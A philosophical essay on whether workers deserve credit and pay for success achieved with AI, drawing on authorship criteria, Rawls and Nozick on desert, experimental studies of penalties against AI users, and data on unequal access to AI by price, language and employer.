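The analogy gives Paul the credit of a supervisor, which is less than Ruth's. Hurshman and colleagues accept that Jones is probably less of an author than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone. They also notice that Jones gets too much credit, because Jones is listed as the only author while Smith, who did the same work, is listed second, after Charlie. *Return of the solo author* makes a similar point about science in general, that a single name on a paper no longer means one researcher did the work alone. The analogy also does not extend to every kind of writing, because finding the words is much of the work of writing a poem.

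Rick doesn't qualify as an author by these criteria, because someone who didn't draft a text must at least have reviewed it critically. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) propose a way to measure how little he added. They first have a language model write a baseline document from the task description alone. Then they break the real document into separate claims, have the model rebuild a text from them, and calculate how improbable that text is for a model that knows only the task. They do the same with the baseline. If the real document is more improbable, they delete some of its claims and try again until the difference disappears. The score is the share of the content they had to delete, so a document that matches the baseline with four claims out of ten left scores 0.6. A report like Rick's should score about zero. Paul's could score well even if the AI wrote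 every sentence, provided that he supplied facts about the client that the AI didn't have.

In tests on news articles, peer reviews and argumentative essays, the method separated documents based on a person's ideas from those that a model had produced from a generic prompt. It has obvious gaps as a measure of desert, because a false claim can be as improbable as a brilliant one, and checking may leave no trace in the text. If Paul had given the AI nothing beyond the task, read its report closely, found no mistakes and changed nothing, he would score the same as Rick. He would still seem to deserve more, because he would have caught a mistake if there had been one. Douglas used this kind of reasoning for Kerr, whose case turned on the effort she would have made.

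Rick's best defence is that he chose the right tool. If he knew from experience that the AI gets this sort of report right, forwarding the report unread was a sound judgement that saved several hours, and we do pay people for sound judgement. But he can't claim this if he was just lazy and lucky. Even if his judgement was sound, it isn't worth much, because the other three had the same AI and could have typed the same sentence.

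It is harder to say whether Pam deserves the credit for her report. She set the goal, but over three days the agent chose which records to rely on, which explanations to drop and when to stop. Someone who commissions a house decides a lot about it but isn't its architect, so executive control has to mean more than commissioning if it is to earn Pam the credit. Douglas's driver took part in choosing the technology. Pam could do something comparable by approving the agent's plan, checking on it each day, or designing tests that a bad report would fail, but skimming the result isn't enough.

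Pam may not be able to check everything, because that could take as long as doing the work. Large research teams have the same problem. Hurshman and colleagues discuss Neil Levy's objection that no single author can vouch for every part of a study with hundreds of contributors. They suggest that it may be enough if some human answers for each part and a senior author makes sure that the others are trustworthy. Pam has no human colleagues to answer for the parts, so this standard doesn't excuse her from checking. We can still credit her with what she did. Picking a question worth three days of an agent's time, or devising a test that exposes its errors, can take rare skill, and the longer agents work unsupervised, the more a worker's claim to credit will rest on such skills. But that credit is for running agents well, not for working out why the client's costs rose.

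### The people whose work trained the model

Some of what Paul's AI contributed came from people he has never heard of. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher accepting a ChatGPT paragraph whose ideas closely follow an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The researcher has never read the paper, and ChatGPT doesn't mention it.

Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in ordinary plagiarism, taking credit one didn't earn and depriving the source of credit she did. A researcher who discloses exactly how he used the AI avoids the first, but if the output repeats an idea Smith published, she still goes unrecognised. Nobody may be to blame for this, because the researcher couldn't have known about her and a language model isn't a moral agent. It may also be unclear whether the model drew on her work at all. The Bible appears so often in training data that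 its influence on a model is hard to doubt, but a match with one obscure article could be a coincidence.

Under guidelines reported in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, authors must take responsibility even for sources they fail to acknowledge. Paul can search for earlier work that resembles what the AI gave him, as Earp and colleagues suggest scholars do, but however careful he is, he can't find every source it drew on.

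The debt doesn't make Paul's success much less deserved, if responsibility isn't a fixed sum to be divided between him and Smith. He can't take credit for having Smith's idea, but he can for seeing that it answered the client's question, much as he could if he had found it in a library. Smith is owed recognition when someone can trace the idea to her. Payment is a separate matter, because Paul has at least paid for his access to the model, and it is mainly the developer selling that access who profits from the writing of millions of people, none of whom made a noticeable difference alone.

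### Counting the AI as part of the person

If the extended mind thesis is right, using AI could be part of a person's own thinking rather than help with it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the thesis in 1998 with the story of Inga and Otto, who both want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was at that address even before he looked. More generally, they argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in someone's head, we shouldn't refuse to count it just because it happens outside.

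The thesis might mean that the analysis of the client's costs was Rick's own thinking, even though it took place in a data centre. He would then have outsourced nothing, and the argument from shared responsibility would not apply to him.

The analogy with Otto is loose, however. Otto had accepted the address before he wrote it down, but Rick had never considered the AI's conclusions about the client before. Clark and Chalmers mention earlier endorsement as a possible further condition, though they doubt that it is essential. The thesis also works against the argument from authorship, because the near-automatic acceptance that Clark requires leaves no room for the critical review that Hurshman and colleagues require.

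Even if the AI is part of Rick's mind, he doesn't automatically deserve credit for what it does. Much of what happens in our minds is not our achievement. A tune that pops into someone's head is in a sense hers, but she did nothing to earn praise for it. Douglas's notion of responsibility requires agency, and Rick doesn't exercise more agency just because the AI counts as part of him. At most, the thesis would make the AI something like a talent rather than a tool. Whether people deserve what their talents bring them is disputed, and because all four workers have the same AI, this talent couldn't justify paying one more than another.

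### How people judge assisted success

Several of these arguments start from the feeling that a person who had help deserves less. Researchers have measured how common that feeling is and what triggers it.

The intuition that help makes success less deserved is weaker for drugs than one might expect. In *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016) asked 94 American adults about Alex, a student who takes prescription pills to think faster while preparing for exams. About 59% found such pills unacceptable and 60% thought them unfair, but only 33% denied that Alex would deserve praise for doing well, while 51% thought he would deserve it. Of the participants' answers about unfairness, desert and hollow achievement, only those about unfairness significantly predicted whether they found the pills unacceptable. Alex's classmates hadn't taken the pills,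 so participants may have been objecting to his advantage over them, which would disappear if everyone had the same help.

The reaction to AI is more consistent. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) found across 11 studies with 3,846 participants that people pay workers less for using AI, including when they set real bonuses. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 13 studies and 4,956 participants. The penalty persisted across tasks, forms of pay and perceptions of the work's quality. Participants paid these workers less because they thought the workers had made less effort and were less the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control of the central tasks recovered most of the lost pay. So the participants would probably treat Paul much better than Rick, as Douglas's remarks on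 executive control would suggest.

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. Workers first counted emojis in five grids, and some of them could click a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 British adults each received 40 pence that they could keep or spend on destroying the workers' £1 bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and gained the spender nothing. All the workers they judged had perfect scores, so the only difference was how the workers had achieved them.

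| Grids solved with AI | Bonus destroyed when AI use was observed | Bonus destroyed when the worker reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Everyone in the table had access to the AI, so unequal access can't explain why those who used it most lost the most. People seem to be rewarding those who counted by hand when they didn't have to, which Douglas would call gratuitous effort. But counting emojis has no purpose outside the experiment, and participants could reasonably have thought that effort was the whole point of the task, as in a sport. Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Even for workers who used the AI on every grid, half of the participants destroyed 20% of the bonus or less. Workers who said they had used no AI lost slightly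 more than those known to have used none, presumably because some participants didn't believe them.

Some of these reactions clearly reflect something other than desert. In *When AI Does the Work* (2026), Nikolova, Milanova and Wang describe an experiment in which they told people that identical slogans came either from AI or from a marketing professional. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, participants found the same slogans less creative and less persuasive with the AI label. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored the profiles of 20 others and earned more if their scores matched how many answers those people went on to get right. They gave lower scores to people who had relied on AI, but these scores were predictions about performance, which someone can make without any view about who deserves what.

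People judge workers more harshly for getting help from AI than for getting help from other people. In one of the 2025 studies by Kim and colleagues, help from AI lowered a worker's pay while help from a human raised it. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a similar result by Reif and colleagues, whose 1,215 participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from a coworker. If success were less deserved because the work was outsourced, both kinds of help should count against a worker. One could reply that working well with colleagues is itself a merit, but then directing an AI well might be one too.

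People apply some of the same standards to themselves. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), participants felt less authentic, and more guilty and ashamed, about creative work they had made with AI than about work they had made alone. How people use AI matters here too. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* reports that workers who copied and pasted the AI's answers felt less ownership of the result, while those who actively collaborated with it felt about as much as people who worked without it. But a sense of ownership doesn't prove ownership, since someone could feel proud of a report he never read.

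Intuitions like these are still some evidence about desert. If nearly everyone thinks that Paul deserves more than Rick, anyone who ranks them equally needs to explain why so many people disagree. Agency and effort are also at least the kind of facts about a person that desert could be based on. But surveys can't establish whether people are right to care about effort that made no difference to the result. The reactions may also fade. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, the more regularly participants used language models themselves, the less steeply their punishment rose with a worker's use of AI. If that is because they had become used to the technology, the penalty could shrink without any change in what AI users deserve.

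## Is bought capability different from inborn talent

Now suppose that only Ruth and Rick have the AI, because only their families will pay for it. Aristotle considered a similar case with flutes. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that when several players are equally good, there is no reason to give the better-born ones better flutes, and that the best instrument should go to the best player. He did not object to unequal talent, but his rule would give the AI to Paul before Rick.

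Modern defenders of merit usually want everyone to start with an equally good instrument, but they share his objection to handing instruments out by birth. Applied to AI, the objection becomes this argument:

1. A merit-based defence of an inequality must neutralise social advantage. People deserve to be ahead only so far as their lead doesn't come from family, wealth, schooling, employer or country.
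2. Access to strong AI depends on wealth, employer or country.
3. That access makes a material difference to what people produce and earn.
4. To that extent, people with better access don't deserve to be ahead.

Meritocrats can't easily reject premise 1, since without it a footrace would be fair even if some runners started halfway round the track. But they usually apply it within one country. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) sets out an argument for applying it across countries: we should all try to give people a fair chance in life, and the country someone is born in is a matter of luck. The argument covers everyone, not only the very poor, and doesn't depend on what caused global inequality. The paper acknowledges that philosophers dispute this argument. A meritocrat could reply that we owe equal opportunity only to fellow citizens, but this is harder to defend when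 people in different countries bid for the same online work.

Premise 2 is a factual claim. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) expect suppliers to ration AI by price, subscription, region and institution. They have also noticed universities using special network routes to get better performance from AI services than private users do. For premise 3, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents negotiate with each other, the side with the weaker agent predictably loses.

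How much "to that extent" covers in the conclusion depends on whether we compare the actual case with one where everyone has the AI or one where nobody does. Ruth makes 130 units and Pam makes 60, a gap of 70. If everyone had the AI, the gap would be 15, so access accounts for 55 of the 70 units. If nobody had it, the gap would be 40, so access accounts for only 30. Both are level starts, but taking the AI away from everyone would be wasteful, so universal access seems the better comparison if the supplier could serve all four. Ruth and Paul would be equal either way, so she deserves none of her 30-unit lead over him.

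### From talent to money

Meritocrats are committed to cancelling out social advantage, but they disagree about natural advantage, and many accept it. Those who do have a particular reason to worry about AI. The table shows how much more the talented pair (Ruth and Paul) produce on average than the less talented pair, and how much more the richer pair (Ruth and Rick) produce than the poorer pair.

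| Who has the AI | Average lead of the more talented pair | Average lead of the richer pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone | 15 | 0 |
| Only the richer two | 27.5 | 42.5 |

When nobody has AI, all differences in output come from talent, so a meritocrat who accepts natural advantages can defend all of them. Once the two richer workers buy the AI, family money affects output more than talent does. Workers can now buy some of the capability that once came only from talent, so it has changed from an advantage these meritocrats accept to one they reject.

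Crowcroft and colleagues call this "meritocratic erosion". They describe buyers of premium AI as borrowing abilities, and often overtaking people who were born with the same abilities or developed them through years of study. When a rival can rent a skill that a worker spent ten years learning, she loses the benefit of her effort as well as her natural talent.

AI has this effect only when people have unequal access to it. A stricter meritocrat, who wants to cancel natural advantage too, would prefer universal AI to no AI at all, because it narrows the talented pair's lead. Cancelling natural advantage usually means giving extra resources to people with less talent, but here giving everyone the same resource partly achieves this. This assumes that the less talented gain more from AI, which has some precedent in drugs. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive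 enhancement*, report some evidence that methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, significantly improves cognitive control only in people who do worst without it.

### Rawls on undeserved talent

The mixed view holds only if there is a reason to treat the two kinds of advantage differently, and Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, argues that there isn't one. He starts from a free market in which everyone has the same legal right to compete for any position. Incomes in such a market reflect both talent and class, and he thinks it plainly unjust that they depend so much on things that are "arbitrary from a moral point of view". Even if fair equality of opportunity removed the influence of class completely, incomes would still depend on what he calls the natural lottery, and he sees no more reason to let talent determine incomes than to let social fortune determine them. He concludes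 that anyone troubled by one of these influences should, on reflection, be troubled by the other.

He concludes that nobody deserves their greater natural capacity, any more than they deserve to start life in a richer family. He has similar doubts about effort, because our willingness to try depends in good part on a fortunate upbringing.

Rawls doesn't want to get rid of differences in talent. He says that the natural distribution of abilities is neither just nor unjust, and that justice depends on how institutions deal with it. Under his difference principle, some people may have better prospects than others only if this improves the prospects of the worst off. Talented people can then earn more to cover the cost of their training and to encourage them to use their gifts in ways that help others. If the rules promise them that money, they are entitled to it, but their entitlement doesn't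 show whether the rules should have promised it.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Rawls and Desert* objects that on Rawls's view nobody can deserve anything, because everything we do draws on some trait or circumstance we didn't earn. A nurse who has worked double shifts all winter would deserve her overtime pay no more than an heir deserves his dividends. Many people would rather reject Rawls's premises than accept that conclusion.

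### Nozick's reply

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick looks for the missing step between "people don't deserve their talents" and "talents shouldn't affect what people have". One argument he considers is that people should have only what they deserve, and they don't deserve anything that is partly determined by something undeserved. Since people don't deserve their natural assets, those assets shouldn't affect what they have.

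Nozick points out that Rawls can't use this argument, because Rawls denies that income should follow desert. Meritocrats do believe that income should follow desert, so the argument is a bigger problem for them than for anyone else. Since they can't easily claim that people earned their genes, they have to deny that if a talent is undeserved, whatever it produces is undeserved too.

Nozick denies that people must deserve everything they use to earn something. A painter can earn the right to keep a picture without having earned the ability to paint. Some of the things we use are things we "just may have, not illegitimately", and he sees no need for "the foundations underlying desert" to be deserved "all the way down". He adds that each of us exists because a particular sperm happened to reach the egg. If nothing of moral importance could come from an accident, he argues, no particular person's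 existence could matter morally.

Nozick makes a parallel argument about entitlement, which the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) illustrates with two people, Smith and Jones. Smith was born stronger or better looking than Jones. He doesn't deserve this advantage, but it violates none of Jones's rights, so he is entitled to it and to what he gets by using it. Babcock, in *Nozick, Distributive Justice, and Difference Between Entitlement and Desert*, describes Nozick's general strategy as moving the discussion from desert to entitlement. The entitlement argument supports Smith's right to his income but doesn't show that he deserves it, so a meritocrat needs the argument about the painter.

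### A dilemma for the mixed view

If Rawls is right, the merit-based defence had already failed before anyone had AI, so AI adds nothing new in principle. Rick doesn't deserve his lead over Paul, but Ruth didn't deserve her earlier lead over Rick either.

Even so, Rawls would not treat a bought subscription just like a talent. He lets talent affect income when this helps the worst off, but he also requires fair equality of opportunity. On Gomberg's reading, Rawls's later definition of that principle seems to imply ending all advantages from class position. Paul could therefore complain to a Rawlsian that Ruth's prospects are better than his, even though neither deserves anything in the meritocrat's sense.

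If Nozick is right, Ruth can deserve what her talent brings her. But his reply seems to apply to Rick too, since by Nozick's standards Rick may also have a subscription bought with his parents' money without deserving it. Nozick would welcome this result. He asks why anyone should object to parents leaving a swimming pool to an adult child, when nobody would forbid a child to swim in the family pool. But defending inheritance contradicts premise 1, so a meritocrat can't use the same reply. To accept Ruth's talent as a basis for desert and reject Rick's subscription, the meritocrat must explain why an undeserved foundation is acceptable when it is a talent but not when it is money.

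The most promising explanation of the difference is that a talent is part of the person. Nozick complains that Rawls separates people very sharply from their abilities, and doubts that any coherent idea of a person would survive this. It is difficult to say who Ruth would be without her abilities, whereas Rick without his subscription would be the same man making 60 units. Desert has to rest on a fact about the person, so a talent can support it in a way that a rented tool can't.

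This explanation doesn't fully establish premise 1, though. The skill a child gets from an expensive private tutor is also part of her, so if belonging to the person were enough, bought schooling would be as good a basis for desert as talent. The meritocrat also needs a condition about where the capability came from. Talent meets both conditions, while tutored skill fails the one about its source. AI that works purely as a tool fails both, so it is a worse basis for desert than either.

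Genetic enhancement would blur the categories further, because parents could buy their child an inborn talent. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a decent liberal state where safe enhancements are available to everyone, but many people distrust the authorities and refuse them. He deliberately leaves out unequal access, because he thinks it is somewhat circular to predict a divided society by assuming that only an elite can get the technology. In his scenario, the enhanced and the unenhanced still can't compete on equal terms, and he is puzzled about what equality of opportunity could require.

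His case also exposes a loophole in fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent have the same prospects. If bought traits count as talent, a society where only the rich can buy them would meet this requirement, because rich and poor would no longer have the same talent. Rick could use the same loophole if his AI counted as part of his mind. We can close it by comparing people as they were before anyone bought anything. Ruth and Paul were equals then, so they should have the same prospects.

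Talent and AI also differ in practice. Pam's employer could give her Ruth's AI today, but nobody can give her Ruth's talent. Rawls says we can't call it unjust that people are born with different abilities, because that is a natural fact. But people made the prices, contracts and export rules that determine who can use an AI system.

### The comparison with a good school

Rich parents have long bought their children tutors, books and places at good schools, and most of us still say that the children earned the jobs they got later. A defender of unequal access to AI could ask why buying an AI subscription is any worse.

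Philosophers have had a similar argument about drugs taken to improve thinking. Maslen and colleagues observe that exercise, good nutrition and coffee improve thinking and raise few or no ethical objections. Drugs such as modafinil raise many, although their effects in healthy people are modest and inconsistent. It seems odd to object to a student taking a pill before an exam if we don't object to her having eaten better than another student for eighteen years.

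Comparing AI to schooling doesn't rescue the merit-based defence, because unequal schooling is the standard example of something that equal opportunity has to correct. Rawls wants the school system, public and private, to even out class barriers. If AI is like a private school, it is one of the advantages that, under premise 1, we should neutralise. The comparison does show that we tolerate a lot of unearned advantage while calling the results deserved. Someone who objects to Rick's AI but not to his schooling is inconsistent, but they could resolve this by objecting to both.

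The comparison with coffee is better for the defender, because almost anyone can afford coffee and its effect is small. A cheap AI system that saved everyone a few minutes a day would be equally harmless. But the comparison fails on premise 3 when AI nearly doubles a worker's output, as it does for Rick.

Equal access wouldn't settle every complaint about fairness. Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) reviewed 40 studies of what people outside the academic debate think of cognitive-enhancing drugs, in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*. They sorted the worries about fairness into equality of opportunity, honesty and authenticity. If everyone could get the drug, the worry about opportunity would mostly disappear, but an athlete or student who broke the rules by taking it would still be cheating. They also found that people who didn't use the drugs worried more about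 fairness than people who did, perhaps because few people like to think their own advantages are unfair.

The differences between AI and schooling partly support each side. A child has to work to learn what a school teaches, and she keeps what she learned after the fees stop, whereas Rick loses his 55 extra units when his parents stop paying for AI. So a well-schooled worker has a better claim to deserve her success than Rick does.

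On the other hand, unequal access to AI is easier to correct. Nobody can give a 40-year-old a different childhood, and Rawls concedes that we can't fully achieve fair opportunity as long as some form of the family exists. Some parents read to their children every night and others don't, and most people would hate a government that tried to even this out. We tolerate much family advantage for that reason, but it hardly applies to an adult's AI subscription, because the state could pay for Paul's without telling anyone how to bring up a child.

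The two advantages also tend to go together. *Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education* (2025) collects warnings that free AI tools may do less than paid ones, and that AI could widen the gap between well-funded universities and poorer ones. It also describes research by De Simone and colleagues in which equipment and training overcame many of these disadvantages.

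### Open to anyone who can pay

A defender could instead reject premise 1 and insist that only formal opportunity matters. The employer advertised the post and chose the candidate who would produce the most. No rule stopped Paul from buying the same AI as Rick.

Nozick defends this position well in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He says life is not a race for a prize that someone has set up. People give their own money to others in exchange for things they want, and they usually don't care what handicaps the seller had to overcome. Equalising opportunity takes resources that already belong to somebody. He imagines that his wife chose him over a less intelligent and less handsome suitor. Nozick argues that although he hadn't earned his brains or his looks, the other man would have no right to make other people pay for cosmetic surgery and extra lessons.

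Nozick does see some force in the opposite view. If Rick didn't exist, Paul would get the promotion, so Rick is both better off than Paul and in his way. Nozick also wonders whether it would be fairer to use a magic wand to equip people like Paul without taking anything from anyone. Software is closer to this wand than most goods, because Paul can use the same model as Rick without taking it from him. But Crowcroft and colleagues stress that every request uses energy and network capacity, so someone would have to pay for Paul's share.

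But if life isn't a race, nobody deserves to win it, so this reply defends Rick's income but not the claim that he merits it. If open contests were enough for merit, the wealthy families in the warrior society would have merited every place they won over their underfed rivals. Formal opportunity is also incomplete when a supplier doesn't sell in someone's country. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that people with formal access to AI agents can't necessarily use them effectively.

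### Money the buyer earned

A worker who pays for AI out of her own wages has a better defence than Rick, whose parents pay for his. If she deserved the wages, then on Mulligan's view of equipment she can also deserve what she earns by using the AI. This defence won't help people whose employers supply the AI, but it could cover many individual subscribers.

The difficulty is that she may have earned the money with the help of earlier AI, which she bought with earlier money, and so on back to a head start that she didn't earn. A simple model can tell us how long the head start lasts. Each worker has a base income, which is what she would earn without AI. She spends a share *s* of each year's income on AI, and every euro she spends adds *r* euros to her income the next year:

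income next year = base + *s* × *r* × income this year

If two workers have the same base, *s*, and *r*, the base cancels out when we subtract one income from the other, so next year's gap is *s* × *r* times this year's.

Suppose Ruth starts on €110, thanks to her family, and Paul starts on €90. They both have a base of €80, spend a tenth of their income on AI and get back two euros for each one they spend. A year later she has €102 and he has €98. The year after that, they have €100.40 and €99.60. The gap has gone from €20 to €4 to 80 cents, and both incomes are approaching €100. The gap shrinks because an extra euro of income buys ten cents of extra AI, which brings in only twenty cents. For the gap to grow, the extra euro would have to bring in more than a euro. If the share of income spent on AI, *s*, stayed at 0.1, the return on each euro spent, *r*, would have to be above 10. At 12,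 the gap would be €24 after one year and €28.80 after two.

Under the original assumptions, Ruth's defence works. By the third year her family's help is worth 16 cents to her, so she can fairly say that she earned the money she spends on AI, at least if she earned her base. But in this model, leads that people deserve vanish just as fast, as Ruth's would if she had started on €110 because she had worked nights for a year.

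*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) predicts that inequalities from access to AI agents are likely to compound, because the agents keep doing valuable work. In this model, an ordinary return on AI isn't enough to make the gap compound. Several factors the model leaves out could do so, and the table shows how the gap changes when we add them one at a time.

| Change to the model | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Long run |
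| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €20 | €4 | €0.80 | €0 |
| Ruth's base is €20 higher than Paul's | €20 | €24 | €24.80 | €25 |
| The AI costs at least €10 a year | €20 | €22 | €20.40 | €20 |
| Ruth spends 20% of her income on AI and Paul 5% | €20 | €35 | €40.70 | €44.40 |
| Whoever earned more last year gets a €50 bonus | €20 | €54 | €60.80 | €62.50 |
| 85% of the gap also carries over through reputation | €20 | €21 | €22.05 | No limit |

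A difference in base income could come from schooling or from living in a richer country. AI makes such a gap a quarter larger, but doesn't make it grow forever.

The minimum price harms Paul differently. A tenth of his €90 is €9, so he can't buy the AI and his income falls to €80. Ruth always has just enough to buy it. Paul is then permanently €20 behind her because he is €2 short each year, even though the AI would earn him twice what it cost. He could escape this trap with a small loan or by spending an eighth of his income instead of a tenth. How serious the trap is in practice depends on how much the best systems cost relative to people's incomes, and on whether cheaper ones are nearly as good.

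The bonus stands for winner-take-all contests, such as a promotion or a contract that only one bidder can get. Most of the €62.50 is the bonus, and AI adds only €12.50. But Ruth wins the bonus every year because she was ahead the year before, and she was ahead in the first year because of her family. She pays for all her AI out of her own wages, but without that first €20, Paul would have had the same chance of earning those wages.

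## Who can use the best AI systems

How much Paul's €2 shortfall matters depends on what he can use instead. The four-worker example gives Ruth and Rick the best AI and leaves Paul and Pam with none, but in late 2026 Paul would probably have a free chatbot. If it gave him half the 30 units the best AI would, he would make 115, the same as Rick and 15 fewer than Ruth. Premise 2, that access to strong AI depends on wealth, employer or country, is therefore mostly about differences of degree.

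*Agentic Inequality*, by Matthew Sharp and three co-authors, sorts these differences into availability, quality and quantity. The paper is about AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, but the categories also apply to chatbots.

Availability is whether someone can use a system at all. A supplier has to offer it where she lives, and the law has to allow it. She also has to be able to afford it, use it in a language she knows and understand how to work it. Turning a model into a working agent takes extra software and some expertise.

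An AI system's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which other software and data it can access, and how it tends to behave. An agent that behaves aggressively may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and his co-authors expect reasoning and connections to other software to matter most for inequality, because an agent without those connections can only give advice.

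Quantity is how many agents a person can run. Someone with twenty agents can try twenty approaches to a problem at once, which the paper compares to directing a workforce instead of using a better tool. The research it cites found that adding agents helped more on harder tasks, but agents that are too alike soon duplicate one another's work. Several different weaker agents can also outperform one stronger agent, so a person may be able to make up for low quality with quantity.

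### What individuals can buy

Most people who use AI don't pay for it. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July, and a little over 50 million of them, or about one in eighteen, were paying subscribers. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly to look things up, but far fewer people ran agents that write software. So a basic system is widely available, and the larger differences are in how good a system people can use and how much they can use it.

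The British journalist James O'Malley (2026) writes in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and still uses up his allowance, after which he cannot make more requests for hours or even days. For $100 a month, he could have five times the allowance. Light users on the $20 plan pay no more per unit of use, but anyone who relies on AI all day needs five times the budget.

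These prices indicate roughly how common Paul's trap is. He could spare a tenth of his income for AI. At that rate, anyone who earns at least $2,400 a year can buy the $20 plan, and anyone who earns at least $12,000 can buy the $100 plan. Most full-time workers in rich countries could therefore escape the trap if they thought the AI was worth the price. Many workers in poorer countries couldn't buy the larger plan, and some couldn't buy either.

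Users of some languages also get less for the same money. AI companies measure use in tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks up text, and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes research that found that, among the 20 languages most used online, the language with the highest token count took between 1.5 and 5 times as many tokens as the one with the lowest. Across 200 languages, the ratio reached 17 in one model. If a plan limits tokens, someone whose language takes five times as many would have to buy the $100 plan to do what an English speaker does for $20. She would also wait longer for answers, and the model could take into account less of her earlier work.

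How efficiently models handle a language depends on more than its number of speakers. Asturian has few speakers, but models handle it fairly efficiently because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles languages that are common in the training data. People don't choose their first language, so speaking one that models handle efficiently is a clear case of social advantage.

*Agentic Inequality* cites research showing that ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it by writing ordinary sentences. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, cites Washington Post reporting that in the United States, rich people in affluent areas use AI more while disadvantaged regions lag behind.

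Some people get a large allowance through an institution. 东方财富网's *Token越发成为日常资源，我们还要关注什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that universities including Tongji have given staff and students free tokens, often more than 100 million each. It also mentions a shopping livestream that sold 100,000 one-month AI memberships worth about 2 trillion tokens, or about 20 million per membership. At that rate, a student given more than 100 million tokens received at least five months' worth for free, while an equally able student elsewhere had to pay.

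### What employers pay for

For many workers, the employer decides how good an AI system they have. The corporate card company Ramp publishes monthly figures on what its business customers spend. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the amounts for October, and Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives those for June.

| AI spending per employee per month | June 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
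| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of firms | $7,450 | $10,200 | +37% |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 | +31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |

The median firm's spending grew slightly faster than that of the top 1%, so the ratio of top to median spending fell from about 655 to 625. But the difference in dollars grew from about $7,400 to $10,200, and the top firms' extra dollars buy a lot more AI than the median firm's. Someone who cares about relative shares could still call the lower ratio a small step towards equality.

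These figures exaggerate the differences between workers in one way and understate them in another. As TechInformed explains, Ramp counts spending on cloud computing as well as subscriptions. A start-up that sells an AI product may therefore spend thousands of dollars per employee to serve its customers, while its staff use no more AI than other people. The figures understate the differences because the median covers only firms that buy AI, and about 43% of the businesses in Ramp's data buy none.

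For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American executives in March how much their firms would spend on AI that year, including hardware, training and technical support. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee, close to Ramp's October median, which comes to $196 over a year. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee. The average was $3,470 in professional and business services but about $900 in manufacturing, so an analyst at a consultancy is likely to have much better tools than an equally good analyst at a manufacturer.

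A large budget could in principle buy many agents that work day and night. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested whether this happens by looking at which days businesses use tokens. If agents mostly worked by themselves, use would hold up at weekends, but it falls sharply, as other corporate card spending does. The drop presumably holds for the heaviest users too, since Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money OpenAI and Anthropic earn. One worker may still direct ten agents at once, but for now the advantage of running more agents seems to depend on having a person there to direct them.

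### Permission and training

Colleagues in the same office can differ in how they use AI, and budgets don't explain why. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danes in 11 occupations that ChatGPT was likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records (*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, 2024). Of those surveyed, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers, who handle sensitive information.

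Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 12 points between colleagues in the same workplace who did the same kinds of task, so different jobs explain little of it. Each additional year of age lowered the likelihood of use by 0.7 points. Users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, but with other characteristics held constant, workers who earned 122% more were only 10 points more likely to use it. Years of schooling and school grades made no difference.

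These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and few workers needed an expensive plan at the time. But they show that people can leave even a cheap tool unused. When asked why, workers mostly mentioned employer restrictions and a need for training. Of those who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it in the next two weeks.

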